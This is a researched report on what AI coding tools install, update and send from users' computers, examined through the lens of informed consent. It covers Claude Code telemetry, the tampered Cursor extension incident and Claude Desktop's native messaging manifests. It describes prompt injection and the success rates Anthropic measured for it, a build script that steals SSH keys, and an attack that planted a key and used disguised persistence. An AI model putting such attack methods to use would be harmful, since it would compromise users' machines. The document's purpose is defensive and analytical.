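# Do AI coding tools disclose what they install and change on a user's computer, and what should they have to disclose?

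## What does a coding agent do to a computer, and what would informed consent to it involve?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files, runs commands and uses other tools to carry out a software task. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor are among the best known. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that such products have millions of users. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through it on the user's computer, often with no further input. It may install packages (bundles of code that other people have written), change settings, start other programs and send data over the network.

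Developers' tools have always installed software and made changes on users' computers, but until recently a person chose which commands to run. With a coding agent, the model makes that choice, perhaps many times an hour, and the user learns of it only as far as the tool's design allows. Whether these tools disclose enough, and whether a user's approval amounts to informed consent, depends on how an agent changes a computer and what consent requires.

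### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. A second piece of software, the harness, opens files and starts programs for it, and the two together make up the agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this arrangement in Codex CLI, the version of OpenAI's agent that runs on the user's machine.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, the maker's standing instructions, a description of the folder the agent is working in, and a list of tools the model may call. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to, for example, read a file or run a command. One of Bolin's examples is a call to the shell (the program that executes typed commands) with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a project's introductory file. The harness runs the command, adds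 the output to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a message and no tool call.

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, then report in a one-line closing message that it added the file the user wanted. But as Bolin points out, the agent's main output is often the code it has written or edited on the machine. The model composes its closing message from the text its tool calls returned. If a command changed a settings file and printed nothing about it, the change never entered the prompt, and the model has no basis for reporting it.

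How much the harness can show also depends on the tool. Zhong and colleagues distinguish built-in tools from the shell tool. The harness's own code carries out a built-in file edit, so it can show the exact file and change. With the shell tool, the harness only passes on a command as text, and the program that command starts may read or change any number of files. Many agents can also use MCP servers, which are programs that supply extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Bolin writes that Codex confines commands run through its own shell tool but leaves MCP servers to enforce their own limits. An MCP server can also change its list of tools during a conversation.

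The agent does all of this with the user's own privileges. Operating systems mostly grant permissions to accounts, and a program inherits much of what the account that started it can do. Unless something stops it, an agent's command can read and change not only the project but also family photos, saved login keys and the configuration of unrelated programs. Harnesses limit this access with approval prompts, command filters and sandboxes (environments that limit which files and network addresses a command can reach), but they vary considerably in how much they restrict.

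### Three layers of system effects

Here, a "system effect" means any change or access to files, settings, packages, background processes, network traffic or credentials on the user's machine. Suppose someone installs a coding agent, opens a project a colleague sent, and types "set up this project". By the time the agent reports that the project is ready, the computer has changed in three layers.

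The installer changes the computer before the user gives the agent any instructions. It copies the program to disk, and it may also add an entry to the list of places where the shell looks for commands, put an extension into the code editor, or set a helper program to start at login. The maker wrote these steps, and they are much the same on every machine, so the maker could list them all in advance.

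Once installed, the product keeps working between requests. It may fetch and install updates, send telemetry (usage or diagnostic data) to its maker, or keep a helper program running. Users can easily miss this background activity because nothing they do triggers it. In *Spyware vs. Spyware*, Grimmelmann recounts how the video-calling company Zoom ran a small web server on its users' Macs, which Apple then deleted through an update without notifying users. The maker knows about background effects too, although an update can add new ones long after the user accepted the old ones.

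The task itself causes further changes. To "set up this project", the agent would probably read the introductory file, find that the project needs certain packages, and run a package manager to fetch them. The package manager also fetches transitive dependencies, which are packages that the requested packages need, and it may run install scripts, which are code that a package executes on the user's machine during installation. If a later command fails because the shell cannot find a newly installed program, the agent may edit the shell's configuration file, which affects every other project on the computer. It may also start a local database and leave it running. These effects result from the project's files, the work of package authors the user has never heard of, and the commands the model happened to generate, not from choices made by anyone at the agent's maker.

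A maker that doesn't disclose an installer or background effect has withheld something it knew, but it may have had no way to predict a task effect. A task effect can also become a background effect. An agent that installs an MCP server during a task, for example, has added a program that may start again in every later session, even though the user only wanted help with one project.

### The elements of informed consent

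A usable standard for informed consent comes from work on web browsers. In 2000 Batya Friedman, Lynette Millett and Edward Felten wrote *Informed Consent Online*, a University of Washington technical report with criteria for consent in online interactions. They drew on the ethics of research with human subjects, including the Belmont Report of 1978. Their test case was the cookie, a small file that a website stores through a visitor's browser. *Cookies and web browser design*, by Millett, Friedman and Felten, applied the criteria to five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, summarises the model in five elements: disclosure and comprehension, which make consent informed, and voluntariness, competence and agreement, which are needed for it to count as consent.

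Default consent is agreement that a tool's maker infers because someone installed the tool, kept its default settings or clicked through a prompt. It can fall short on all five.

Disclosure means giving accurate information about the benefits and harms one might reasonably expect from an action. *Cookies, Web Browsers, and Informed Consent Online* (2001), a set of University of Washington lecture slides on the same project, also includes the purpose of the action and, for any data collection, what is collected, who can see it, how long it is kept, what it is used for and how the person's identity is protected. Someone who only installed a tool may have received none of this. An approval prompt that displays a command discloses more, but it shows the mechanism without explaining the possible consequences. For example, `npm install` identifies the JavaScript package manager but doesn't tell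 the user that strangers' code may be about to run with access to their home folder. According to Friedman and colleagues, browsers in 1999 had the same fault because they gave users some facts about cookies but left out the harms and benefits.

Comprehension means that the person interprets the disclosure accurately, which a click does not show. It is hardest to achieve for people who use an agent because they cannot write shell commands. When an approval prompt consists of a shell command, they have to judge the work they delegated. *Model for Informed Consent Online*, a later design guide to the method, recommends avoiding jargon, describing choices by their potential effects rather than their technical mechanisms, and testing in the field whether people understand. Most approval prompts that show only a command would clearly fail the second recommendation.

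An action is voluntary if nobody controls or coerces it. Outright coercion is rare here, but the University of Washington slides also count it as coercion when people have only one reasonable way to get a service they need. An employer may require a particular agent, or a product may bundle a component that the user can refuse only by giving up the product. A prompt that appears forty minutes into a task, when refusing means abandoning the work, also puts more pressure on the user than the same prompt at the start. How serious this is depends on the alternatives. A developer who can choose among several agents is hardly coerced, unless they all have the same defaults.

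Competence refers to the mental, emotional and physical capacities a person needs to consent, which young people are the usual example of lacking. Adult developers seldom lack competence, but they may lack expertise, which belongs under comprehension. Still, default consent involves no checks, so a fourteen-year-old's click looks the same as anyone else's. The model also does not cover the related problem of authority. A competent employee may have no right to accept changes to a company's laptop.

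Agreement requires a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and the person must be able to withdraw it at any time. Friedman and colleagues describe a novice user in 1999 whose newly installed browser, as in 1995, accepted every cookie without telling them, so the user never had an occasion to decline. An "always allow" button in a coding agent raises a related difficulty, because it covers commands that do not exist yet. Withdrawing agreement is harder still, because stopping an agent prevents further tool calls but does not reverse earlier ones, and uninstalling the product may not undo its changes.

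Friedman's group added a further criterion, minimal distraction, when they built and tested a modified version of the Mozilla browser. People who face a stream of requests about trivial matters may have stopped paying attention by the time a serious one arrives, and if the requests become a nuisance, they will accept or decline without thinking. Writers on coding agents call this approval fatigue. A tool that asked about everything would formally satisfy disclosure but wear out the attention that comprehension and agreement depend on.

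A developer might fairly argue, up to a point, that asking for a working project is itself consent to installing the packages it needs. The model allows for this. In the design guide, designers first decide whether a capability is exempt from informed consent, and then take care with implicit consent. In the setup example, the request clearly covers downloading packages into the project folder. It is much less clear that it covers editing the user's shell configuration, and it surely does not cover a package's script reading the user's login keys. A request authorises the steps that the person making it would expect, and people who know less about software expect fewer of them.

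### Documented, shown, understood, agreed to

Arguments about whether a tool "told" its users something often run four different claims together. The table separates them, with telemetry as the example.

| Claim | What has to be true | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | The maker's website or manual states that the tool sends usage data | The page itself, with a date |
| Shown | A notice about the data appears on the user's screen at the relevant time | The screens that a new user passes through |
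| Understood | The user knows what leaves the machine and who receives it | The user's own correct account |
| Agreed to | The user accepts, with a real chance to decline | A recorded choice, and a visible way to refuse |

None of these guarantees the next. A maker can document an effect on a page that almost no user opens. A prompt can show a command to someone who cannot understand it, and that person can still press "yes". An expert who has read the manual may understand the telemetry and object to it, but find no way to turn it off.

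Users can refuse a change if they are told about it beforehand, but if they are told afterwards they can at best repair its effects. In a long task, a line that scrolls past among several hundred others has barely been shown to the user.

Documentation is still useful because researchers, employers and regulators can check a maker's conduct against it, which they cannot do with a screen that is no longer displayed. But a notice comes from the party that wants the user's agreement. *Informed Consent for Web-based Transactions*, a privacy design pattern built on the same elements, acknowledges the drawback that a site limits and shapes the information it gives in order to obtain consent, so the user may still not know the actual consequences.

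### What "full" disclosure could mean

A browser had the whole cookie before storing it and could have shown it to the user, but a harness has no such record of what a command will do before running it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs `cargo build`, the standard command for compiling a Rust project, on a project with a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and modifies the shell configuration. The approval prompt shows a harmless-looking build command. Afterwards the user does not know what happened, and the agent has no more information than the user.

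Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, list three sources of uncertainty that agents add. Agents are nondeterministic, so the same request may lead to different commands on different days. Their range of actions is open-ended. And they cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, so a sentence in a project's files can change what they do. Even a maker willing to disclose everything therefore cannot give a complete list of effects before the task begins.

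Some disclosure is still required, because Friedman and colleagues define disclosure by what one might *reasonably expect*, and much about an agent's task is foreseeable in kind if not in detail. For example, anyone who knows the package manager can say whether it will run an unfamiliar package's install script, and with what access, even though nobody can say in advance which files the script will touch.

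For the installer and the background layer, "full" can keep its ordinary meaning of a complete list, given before the effects occur, with a new notice when an update adds to it. For the task layer, it has to mean a combination of three things. The first is a statement of which folders the agent can write to, which network addresses it can reach and which credentials it can read. This statement is reliable only if the limits are enforced, and a user who assumed that a limit on Codex's shell tool also covered MCP servers, for instance, would be misled. The second is an acknowledgement of what is unknown. For example, a prompt can include a warning that a command will run code that neither the user nor the agent has examined. The third is a report afterwards of what changed, based on the files themselves, because the model's closing message can omit whatever its tools did not print.

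A raw list of every file that a project setup created or changed would be complete but not very useful, because hardly anyone would find the one altered line in the shell configuration. Michael and Roesner describe the same tension in permissions generally: people who face too many decisions tend to grant too much, while automatic approval spares them the decisions but reduces transparency and control. A sensible reading of "full" disclosure would thus show the user the unexpected and far-reaching effects and keep the rest in a record that the user can open. For some effects, that record comes too late. A user can often restore a file that a script changed, but if the script has copied a login key to a stranger's server, the user can only replace the key. Effects like that need to be disclosed before the command runs.

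## What do coding tools install and switch on by default, and where do they say so?

Most makers of coding tools document much of what their installers and background processes do, but users have to find the documentation themselves. Automatic updates and telemetry are usually on by default, and users who don't want them have to look up how to turn them off.

### What a Claude Code installation leaves on the computer

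Anthropic documents Claude Code in enough detail to follow an installation from start to finish. The user pastes one command into a terminal. On macOS and Linux, according to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's setup instructions, the installer keeps program versions in a folder inside the user's home directory, with a launcher that points to the current one. Claude Code checks for updates at each start and periodically while it runs, downloads them in the background, and switches to them at the next start.

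Anthropic says in a short note on the page with the Claude Code install command that native installations update themselves in the background. A developer who gets the command from a colleague may not see that note. The default also depends on the installation method. Users who install Claude Code through Homebrew or WinGet (package managers for macOS and Windows), or through a Linux package manager, have to update it by hand unless they set up automatic updates.

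Users of the self-updating version can turn updates off with either of two settings. `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` stops only the background check, while `DISABLE_UPDATES` also blocks manual updates. Users can also switch from the default `latest` channel to `stable`, which runs about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions.

In October 2025, Anthropic told users in its *System requirements* that they would see a notification about installed updates. A year later, its setup instructions no longer mention this notification for native installations, though the program may still announce successful updates. Anthropic now tells users to run `claude doctor`, a diagnostic command, to see the result of the latest update attempt. It also documents a message that appears in the session footer when an update fails.

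By default, Claude Code's native installer keeps the two newest versions, the current one, and any that a session on the same machine is still running, and deletes the rest. If users replace the launcher with their own script, Claude Code keeps every installed version, and the old ones take up disk space.

It also stores session transcripts on the user's computer, in plain text, for 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Data usage*, as of May 2026, says this lets users resume earlier sessions. A transcript may contain what the agent read, so a password from a settings file could stay in the transcript for weeks after the task.

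Removing all of this takes several steps. Deleting the program leaves the user's settings, permissions, MCP server configurations and session history in `~/.claude/`. The VS Code extension, the JetBrains plugin and the Claude Desktop app (which has also registered itself with other companies' browsers) write to the same folder and recreate it the next time they run, so Anthropic tells users to uninstall them before deleting it. An older installer may also have left a shell alias, a shortcut that makes one typed command stand for another.

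### Telemetry

When Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's service, it sends usage metrics and error reports by default. The metrics go to Anthropic and cover latency, reliability and usage patterns. Anthropic says they contain no code or file paths. The error reports go to Sentry, an outside error-logging company. Users can turn off the metrics and error reports separately, and both are normally off for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft Foundry.

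The variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` turns off metrics, error reports and satisfaction surveys, but it doesn't affect a check that Claude Code makes before it fetches a web page. Claude Code sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, whichever company provides the model, and compares it with a blocklist of unsafe sites. The check protects users, and Anthropic documents both the check and a separate way to disable it. Still, a company that chose Bedrock partly to keep its traffic away from Anthropic would have to read quite far into the documentation to learn that Anthropic receives the names of the sites its agents visit.

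Claude Code sends metrics by default, and Anthropic documents how to opt out, but it asks before uploading session transcripts, which are more sensitive. After a satisfaction survey, Claude Code may ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user selects "Yes", it uploads the conversation and the raw session log, with known types of API key removed but source code left as it is. If the user selects "No" or "Don't ask again", it uploads neither.

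Smaller tools take several approaches. Open Interpreter's *Introduction* to its telemetry and Command Code's *Telemetry* page describe collection that continues until the user opts out. Docker Agent also collects data by default but displays a notice the first time it starts, according to Docker's *Telemetry* page. According to Claude-mem's *Telemetry* page, this memory add-on for Claude Code also has telemetry on by default, but its installer goes further by asking the user about it once and remembering the answer.

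Docker therefore shows its notice, while Claude-mem lets users agree or refuse. But Claude-mem's installer skips the question when it runs non-interactively, which is how a coding agent would usually run it. A user who asks an agent to install Claude-mem may therefore never see the question.

The word "telemetry" also covers different amounts of data. Command Code's maker records which commands people run but not the arguments (the words typed after a command). Docker records positional arguments too, which can include file names. A user who saw only "anonymous usage data" in a notice would not know which of these they were accepting.

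### Editors and their extensions

Many people use a coding agent as an extension, an add-on that runs inside a code editor. Extensions have their own updates, and the editor's maker decides whether those updates install automatically.

VS Code, Microsoft's editor, hosts GitHub Copilot and many other agents. By default, it checks for its own updates in the background, which Microsoft documents for administrators in *Manage updates in enterprise environments*. It also updates extensions automatically, but since version 1.123, released in June 2026, it first waits until a new version has been public for two hours. Microsoft describes the wait as extra protection against "potentially compromised releases" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). GitHub (2026) also lists the delay in its July summary of changes to Copilot in VS Code. During the wait, users can open the extension's details to see why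 it hasn't updated, or press a button to update it immediately.

Extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI skip the wait, according to WinBuzzer's *VS Code 1.123 Turns AI Sessions Into Project Memory* (2026). That presumably includes GitHub Copilot and Codex, while Anthropic's Claude Code extension has to wait. An attacker who published under an exempt company's name would reach users sooner.

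VS Code used to update extensions even after the user had disabled them, and NT Compatible, a software news site, describes those updates as silent. Since version 1.125, also from June 2026, a disabled extension updates only when the user enables it again, according to Microsoft's release notes, *Visual Studio Code 1.125*.

Cursor, an editor built from VS Code's code, has its own extension marketplace. The chief technology officer of the security firm Phorion told Ars Technica that Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user changes the setting. The remark appears in a summary by the anoni.net community, *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026).

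Editors can influence what people install by recommending extensions. Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and ByteDance's Trae all inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, some of which did not exist in Open VSX, the registry these editors use. An attacker could have published malicious code under one of the missing names, and the editor could then have recommended it. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* summarises the problem, which the security firm Koi discovered. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* credits the Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, with verifying the names and adding protections.

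TechLife, a less authoritative source, reports that Cursor fixed the problem on 1 December 2025. Google at first dismissed the report as "infeasible", then removed 13 recommendations later that month. Windsurf had not replied by the time of disclosure. TechLife also reports that hundreds of developers installed placeholder extensions with no features because their editor recommended them. They formally agreed by clicking to install, but many must have assumed that someone had checked the recommendations.

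The table compares the defaults.

| Tool and effect | Default | Where the user is told | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: program updates | On for native and npm installations; off for other package managers | Native updates: beside the install command; details documented | October 2026; install page undated |
| Claude Code: old versions on disk | Keeps the two newest, plus the current one and any in use | Documented | October 2026 |
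| Claude Code: transcripts on disk | Kept 30 days in plain text | Documented | May 2026 |
| Claude Code: metrics and error reports | On with Anthropic's own service; normally off through other cloud providers | Documented; first-run screens not checked | May 2026 |
| Claude Code: removal | Settings and history need separate deletion | Documented | October 2026 |
| Cursor: extension updates | On | In a setting; installer not checked | November 2026 |
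| VS Code with Copilot: editor updates | On | Documented; installer not checked | Undated |
| VS Code with Copilot or Codex: extension updates | On; two-hour wait for most publishers | Documented; reason for the wait shown in the editor | June 2026 |
| Codex and Gemini CLI: own installers and telemetry | Not checked | Not checked | – |
| Open Interpreter and Command Code: telemetry | On | Documented; installers not checked | Undated |
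| Docker Agent: telemetry | On | Shown at first start | Undated |
| Claude-mem: telemetry | On | Question during interactive installation | Undated |

### Agreeing once to software that keeps changing

A person who installs a coding agent agrees, at most, to the version they install, which may soon be replaced. Morph's *Install Claude Code* (2026), a vendor's guide, lists the current release on 1 October as 2.1.287. A later edition lists 2.1.302, published on 16 October. The last part of the version number rose by fifteen in fifteen days, so someone who installed Claude Code at the start of the month and left the default settings alone could have been running a different version almost every day.

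Most updates probably change nothing that a user would want a say in, but some do. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, Claude Code sent usage metrics to an outside service called Statsig in August 2025, but to Anthropic by May 2026. Informed consent includes knowing who can see the data, so a new recipient calls for a new notice, even if sending data to fewer outside companies may well be better for users. Someone who had read the page in 2025 would have had to read it again to learn of the change, unless Anthropic also announced it elsewhere.

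Defaults can also change. Metrics used to be off by default when Claude Code ran through Bedrock, Vertex or Foundry. From version 2.1.126, a product that embeds Claude Code can set a variable that turns them on by default, so customers who chose one of those services under the earlier default could find metrics on after an update. Anthropic also documents this, and the ordinary off switch still works.

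Asking users about every update would be a poor remedy. At roughly thirty versions a month, they would soon tire of the prompts, and those who clicked "no" would miss security fixes. Once a maker fixes a flaw, attackers can study the fix and look for computers that still run the old version. Almost no one follows release notes, and automatic updates protect the people who don't. In *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor*, Heaton (2026) recommends delaying extension updates, but even he writes that developers usually want background updates because they carry fixes.

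A user who consents to automatic updates is therefore mostly trusting whoever controls the update channel. A user can reasonably agree to receive fixes from Anthropic through Cursor's marketplace without inspecting each one, but only if the code really comes from Anthropic.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace served tampered copies of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's *Security notice*, dated the same day, puts the number of users who may have received the malicious code at 5,000 at most. The code could have run on fewer machines.

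Phorion discovered the attack. In the firm's analysis, *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, Hall (2026) explains that the attacker added a block of code to the start of the Claude Code extension's main file and left the rest looking normal. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before the extension itself started, so users didn't need to open Claude Code or click anything. Because extensions run with the user's permissions, the malicious code had immediate access to local files and source code.

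The code sent the attacker the computer's name, the username, the public IP address, the email address in the user's Git settings, and the names of environment variables, but not their values, which often include passwords and keys. It also added the attacker's key to the file of keys allowed to log in over SSH, tried to switch on the computer's SSH service, and installed a background script that tried to connect to the attacker's server about once a minute.

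The attacker gave these additions names resembling those of background components that legitimate software routinely installs. The updated Japanese edition of the notice, Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, shows that the new key was labeled `svc-telemetry` and the startup entry on Macs was called `com.apple.sysmond`. A user who came across either one would have had little reason to be suspicious.

A programming mistake limited the damage on Macs. The script was meant to turn on remote login if it was off, but macOS requires administrator rights even to check. Without them, the script got an error message that did not contain the word "Off", so it did not try to turn remote login on. Cursor concluded that the attacker could not have logged in to most macOS and Windows machines, because the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to start the SSH service. On those machines the extension still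 added the attacker's key, installed the background script and sent out the computer's details. Hall points out that the mistake did not protect anyone who already had remote login on.

Users then depended on what Cursor told them. The first notice named only version 2.1.313, and Cursor added 2.1.312 the next day. Until then, someone with 2.1.312 could have read the notice and concluded that they weren't affected. Cursor also published scripts that remove the malicious components and a command that checks for the attacker's key. It notified affected users in the app and by email.

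The scripts were necessary because updating the extension did not undo the attack. Anoni.net reports that the clean version Anthropic released, 2.1.314, left the attacker's startup entries in place. A user whose editor updated to that version automatically would still have had a compromised computer.

Cursor took two weeks to explain what had happened. Phorion's technology chief had told Ars Technica that the malicious version came from Anthropic's official account on Cursor's marketplace, and an independent researcher wrote that Anthropic had been hacked. An Anthropic employee replied that neither the company's systems nor its employees' laptops had been compromised, and that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace.

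On 13 November, Cursor confirmed in *An update on our recent security incident* that Anthropic had not published the copies. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks, a company it used for training and running models, and Fireworks exposed the key. An attacker used it to copy recordings of coding-agent sessions, a few of which still contained login credentials. With those credentials, the attacker reached some of Cursor's internal tools, found another credential there, and used it to place the tampered files directly in the cache that serves the marketplace. Open VSX, which supplies the marketplace, never had the malicious files.

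The recordings came from sessions outside Cursor's Privacy Mode, and Cursor says it had permission to use them for training. So data from the background layer helped an attacker gain control of automatic updates, a risk that even a careful notice about data collection would hardly have prepared users for.

Cursor could tell new users on screen that extensions update themselves and run with the same access as the editor. Users could then decide whether to accept the risk or turn off automatic updates. Cursor could not have warned anyone about the attack itself, because it did not know of it.

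### What a delay would have changed

Cursor already had a setting that might have helped, which lets team administrators choose how many hours a version must have been public before anyone on the team can install it. In *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*, jsimecek asked on Cursor's forum for a delay like VS Code's and was told that teams and individuals could already set one. Heaton notes that the team setting is off by default, and argues that any delay above about 12 hours would have kept the tampered versions out. A list of approved extensions would not have helped, because the tampered versions carried the genuine extension's identifier.

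VS Code's two-hour delay would have left about nine hours of exposure. Developers had already complained that the delay was too short. InfoQ (2026) reports that a Reddit comment saying so received more than 650 upvotes, and that several package managers offer much longer delays.

Heaton's argument may be too optimistic, however. He published it two days before Cursor explained that the attacker had placed the files directly in the cache. A delay is measured from a version's publication, so it does nothing if an attacker replaces the file for a version that is already older than the delay. Cursor does not state when the genuine 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 came out, but at roughly one release a day, 2.1.312 could already have been more than a day old. In that case, even the 24-hour delay that Heaton recommends might have failed.

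Checking that a file comes from its publisher would address this weakness. Anthropic publishes signed checksums for Claude Code's standalone program, which let a user confirm that nobody has altered it. But the documented procedure takes several commands, and few people are likely to run them for every release, so automatic updates would need an automatic check.

A two-hour delay also holds back urgent fixes as well as attacks, though VS Code lets users install a waiting update immediately. WinBuzzer points out that there is no evidence yet on how often VS Code's delay will stop bad releases or slow down important fixes. The delay also gives anyone who happens to look a chance to find out about an update before it runs.

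## What happened when Claude Desktop registered itself with other companies' browsers?

Anthropic documents most of what Claude Code installs, but it did not document what Claude Desktop, its app for chatting with Claude and running its agents, added to other companies' browsers. Alexander Hanff, a privacy researcher, found the addition while debugging his own program on a MacBook. The Brave browser's folder contained a file from Anthropic, although he had never installed a Claude browser extension. He described it in an April 2026 blog post, That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*.

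The file registered a helper program that certain browser extensions could start. Claude Desktop had put copies of the file in the folders of seven browsers, most of which were not installed on the machine Hanff audited. The helper did nothing until a Claude extension called it, and Hanff does not say that anyone had misused it. He complained that nobody had told him about the change or asked his permission.

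### How native messaging works

A browser confines extensions to a sandbox, so an extension can't open the user's files or start programs by itself. Some extensions need to reach a local program, for example to fetch a password from a password manager, and can do so through a native messaging host, a local program that an extension may start and exchange messages with. Google's engineers introduced the mechanism on the Chromium Blog (2013) so that developers could do without NPAPI, an older plug-in system. It works in Chrome and other browsers built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

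According to Google's *Native messaging*, the desktop app must first register its host by saving a small file, the manifest, in a folder where the browser looks for registrations. The manifest gives the host's name, the program's location, and the identifiers of the extensions that may call it. An extension with the `nativeMessaging` permission can then ask the browser for the host by name. The browser finds the manifest, checks that the extension is listed, and starts the program.

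The host runs outside the sandbox with the full privileges of the user's account. A Microsoft browser engineer explains in text/plain's *Web-to-App Communication* (2020) that the host can read and write any file the user can, and connect to the network. Web pages can't call a host directly, which makes the mechanism considerably safer than some older ones, but he warns that a carelessly written host can still create serious vulnerabilities. An app can register a host for a single user without administrator rights, so the user may never see a prompt.

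### What Hanff found

The manifest in Brave's folder, `com.anthropic.claude_browser_extension.json`, pointed to a helper inside Claude Desktop and allowed three browser extensions to start it. Hanff had none of those extensions.

He then audited a second Mac and found the same manifest in seven browsers' folders. The seven copies were identical, with the same MD5 hash (a fingerprint of a file's contents). At the time, Anthropic stated in its Claude Code documentation that the Chrome integration worked with Chrome and Edge but did not yet support Brave, Arc or other Chromium-based browsers. A Chinese edition of the page, Anthropic's *在 Chrome 中使用 Claude Code（测试版）*, has the same wording. The table compares that statement with Hanff's listing.

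| Browser | Installed on the second Mac | Manifest created | Supported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes | 20 December 2025 | Yes |
| Brave | Yes | 19 January 2026 | No |
| Edge | No | 19 January 2026 | Yes |
| Arc, Chromium, Opera, Vivaldi | No | 19 January 2026 | No |

Only Chrome was both installed and supported. Hanff writes that four of the seven browsers were absent, but his own list of applications shows that five were. He leaves Chromium out of his later list of absent browsers, so he understates his case.

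The evidence that Claude Desktop wrote the files is strong. The app's logs record 31 completed installations, and the entries Hanff prints name all seven browsers. macOS also tags files to identify the program that wrote them, and the tags on the two manifests he checked match the tag on Claude Desktop's log.

Hanff's claim that Claude Desktop rewrites the manifests at every launch is likely but less certain. All seven were last modified on the night of 16 April 2026, months after they were created, and the log excerpt shows the installation one second after what looks like a startup message. But Hanff doesn't describe testing this by deleting a manifest, restarting the app and seeing the file return. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) calls the second Mac a clean machine, which can't be quite right because its oldest manifest was almost four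 months old.

On 18 December 2025, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* announced that users could control browser actions from Claude Desktop. The Chrome manifest appeared on Hanff's machine two days later, and the other six a month after that. The announcement doesn't mention these files, so even a user who had read it and liked the feature had no notice that the app would register with Brave or Opera.

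Hanff saw no prompt about the registrations during installation, at first launch or in normal use, and he found no settings page that listed them. The only record he found of the bridge was a log in a folder that macOS hides by default. The app went through the same seven browsers each time, so Anthropic could easily have told users.

### Claude Code had its own connection

Claude Code also uses a native messaging host, with a separate manifest, `com.anthropic.claude_code_browser_extension.json`. Anthropic documents the file's name and location, and says Claude Code installs it the first time a user enables the Chrome integration. Hanff distinguished between the two products in his original post, which was only about Claude Desktop, but he later asked Anthropic to remove both products' manifests.

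Claude Desktop's and Claude Code's browser connections could interfere with each other. *Claude in Chrome MCP Troubleshooting*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that the browser could start Claude Desktop's helper when the user wanted Claude Code's. Claude Code would then report that the extension was not connected, even though everything appeared to be running. Someone who didn't know that Claude Desktop had registered anything would have struggled to find the cause. The guide recommends renaming the unwanted manifest, but if Hanff is right that Claude Desktop rewrites its manifests at every launch, this fix would last only until the next one.

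Hanff relies on Claude Code's documentation for much of what he writes about Claude Desktop's bridge, including all the capabilities he lists, such as reading pages on sites where the user is logged in, filling in forms and recording the screen. These capabilities probably apply to Claude Desktop too, because both products work through the Claude in Chrome extension. But as Malwarebytes points out, Anthropic had not published a detailed account of what data passes between Claude Desktop and the browser.

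### How much risk did the manifests create?

For someone with no Claude extension, very little changed in practice. The browser was allowed to start the helper only for three specific extensions. Hanff accepts this ("At rest, the bridge does nothing") but argues that an unused capability is still a risk, because an attacker might compromise one of the extensions or Anthropic might expand what the helper can do.

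Hanff is right that the registration saves a step for an attacker who has compromised an extension. An extension can't write a manifest from inside the sandbox, and Claude Desktop had already written one. But he overstates the risk when he writes that a compromised extension would immediately let an attacker run code outside the sandbox. An extension can only send the helper messages, so the attacker would also need a flaw in the helper or a function in it that they could abuse. Hanff doesn't demonstrate either, and he labels these as scenarios, not as attacks that have happened.

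Hanff's weakest number concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the model in content it reads, such as a web page. He writes that, by Anthropic's own measurements, such an attack could compromise the feature "roughly one time in four". That is the 23.6% success rate Anthropic measured before it added any defences. With the defences in place at launch, the rate was 11.2%, or about one in nine. Hanff gives both figures but bases his conclusion on the higher one.

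Even the 11.2% figure is a poor measure of the risk to a Claude Desktop user in April 2026. It is the share of attempted attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's tests, not the chance that someone will be attacked. It applies to people who use the extension, which Hanff did not. It also dates from the extension's launch in August 2025, and Anthropic changed the default model that September and again in October. A current estimate would need tests of the newer models and defences.

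The helper is also easier to spot than some accounts suggest. While it's running, it appears in the output of `ps`, the ordinary command for listing processes, and Trail of Bits tells users to look for it there. Hanff, however, writes that native messaging hosts don't appear in any standard macOS process display. Antiy CERT's *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels*, from a Chinese security company, claims that users can't find the helper even with a command-line search. The manifests are harder to find, since Hanff knew of no screen in macOS, the browsers or Claude Desktop that lists registered hosts.

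Companies have more control than individuals. text/plain describes a policy that Microsoft recommends to organisations using Edge. It makes the browser ignore any host registered for a single user, so on Windows an administrator would have to approve a host by installing it for the whole machine. Someone with a personal laptop is unlikely to have heard of the setting.

### Was it spyware?

Other people confirmed Hanff's basic finding, though mostly in less detail. Malwarebytes reported on 22 April that users on Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn were seeing the same files, but it did not describe a test of its own. eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that Noah Kenney, a security researcher at Digital 520, confirmed the finding in an email to The Register. The Trail of Bits guide independently lists the same manifest and helper, though only for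 Chrome. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Macs, and neither Malwarebytes nor eWeek could say what the app did on Windows or Linux.

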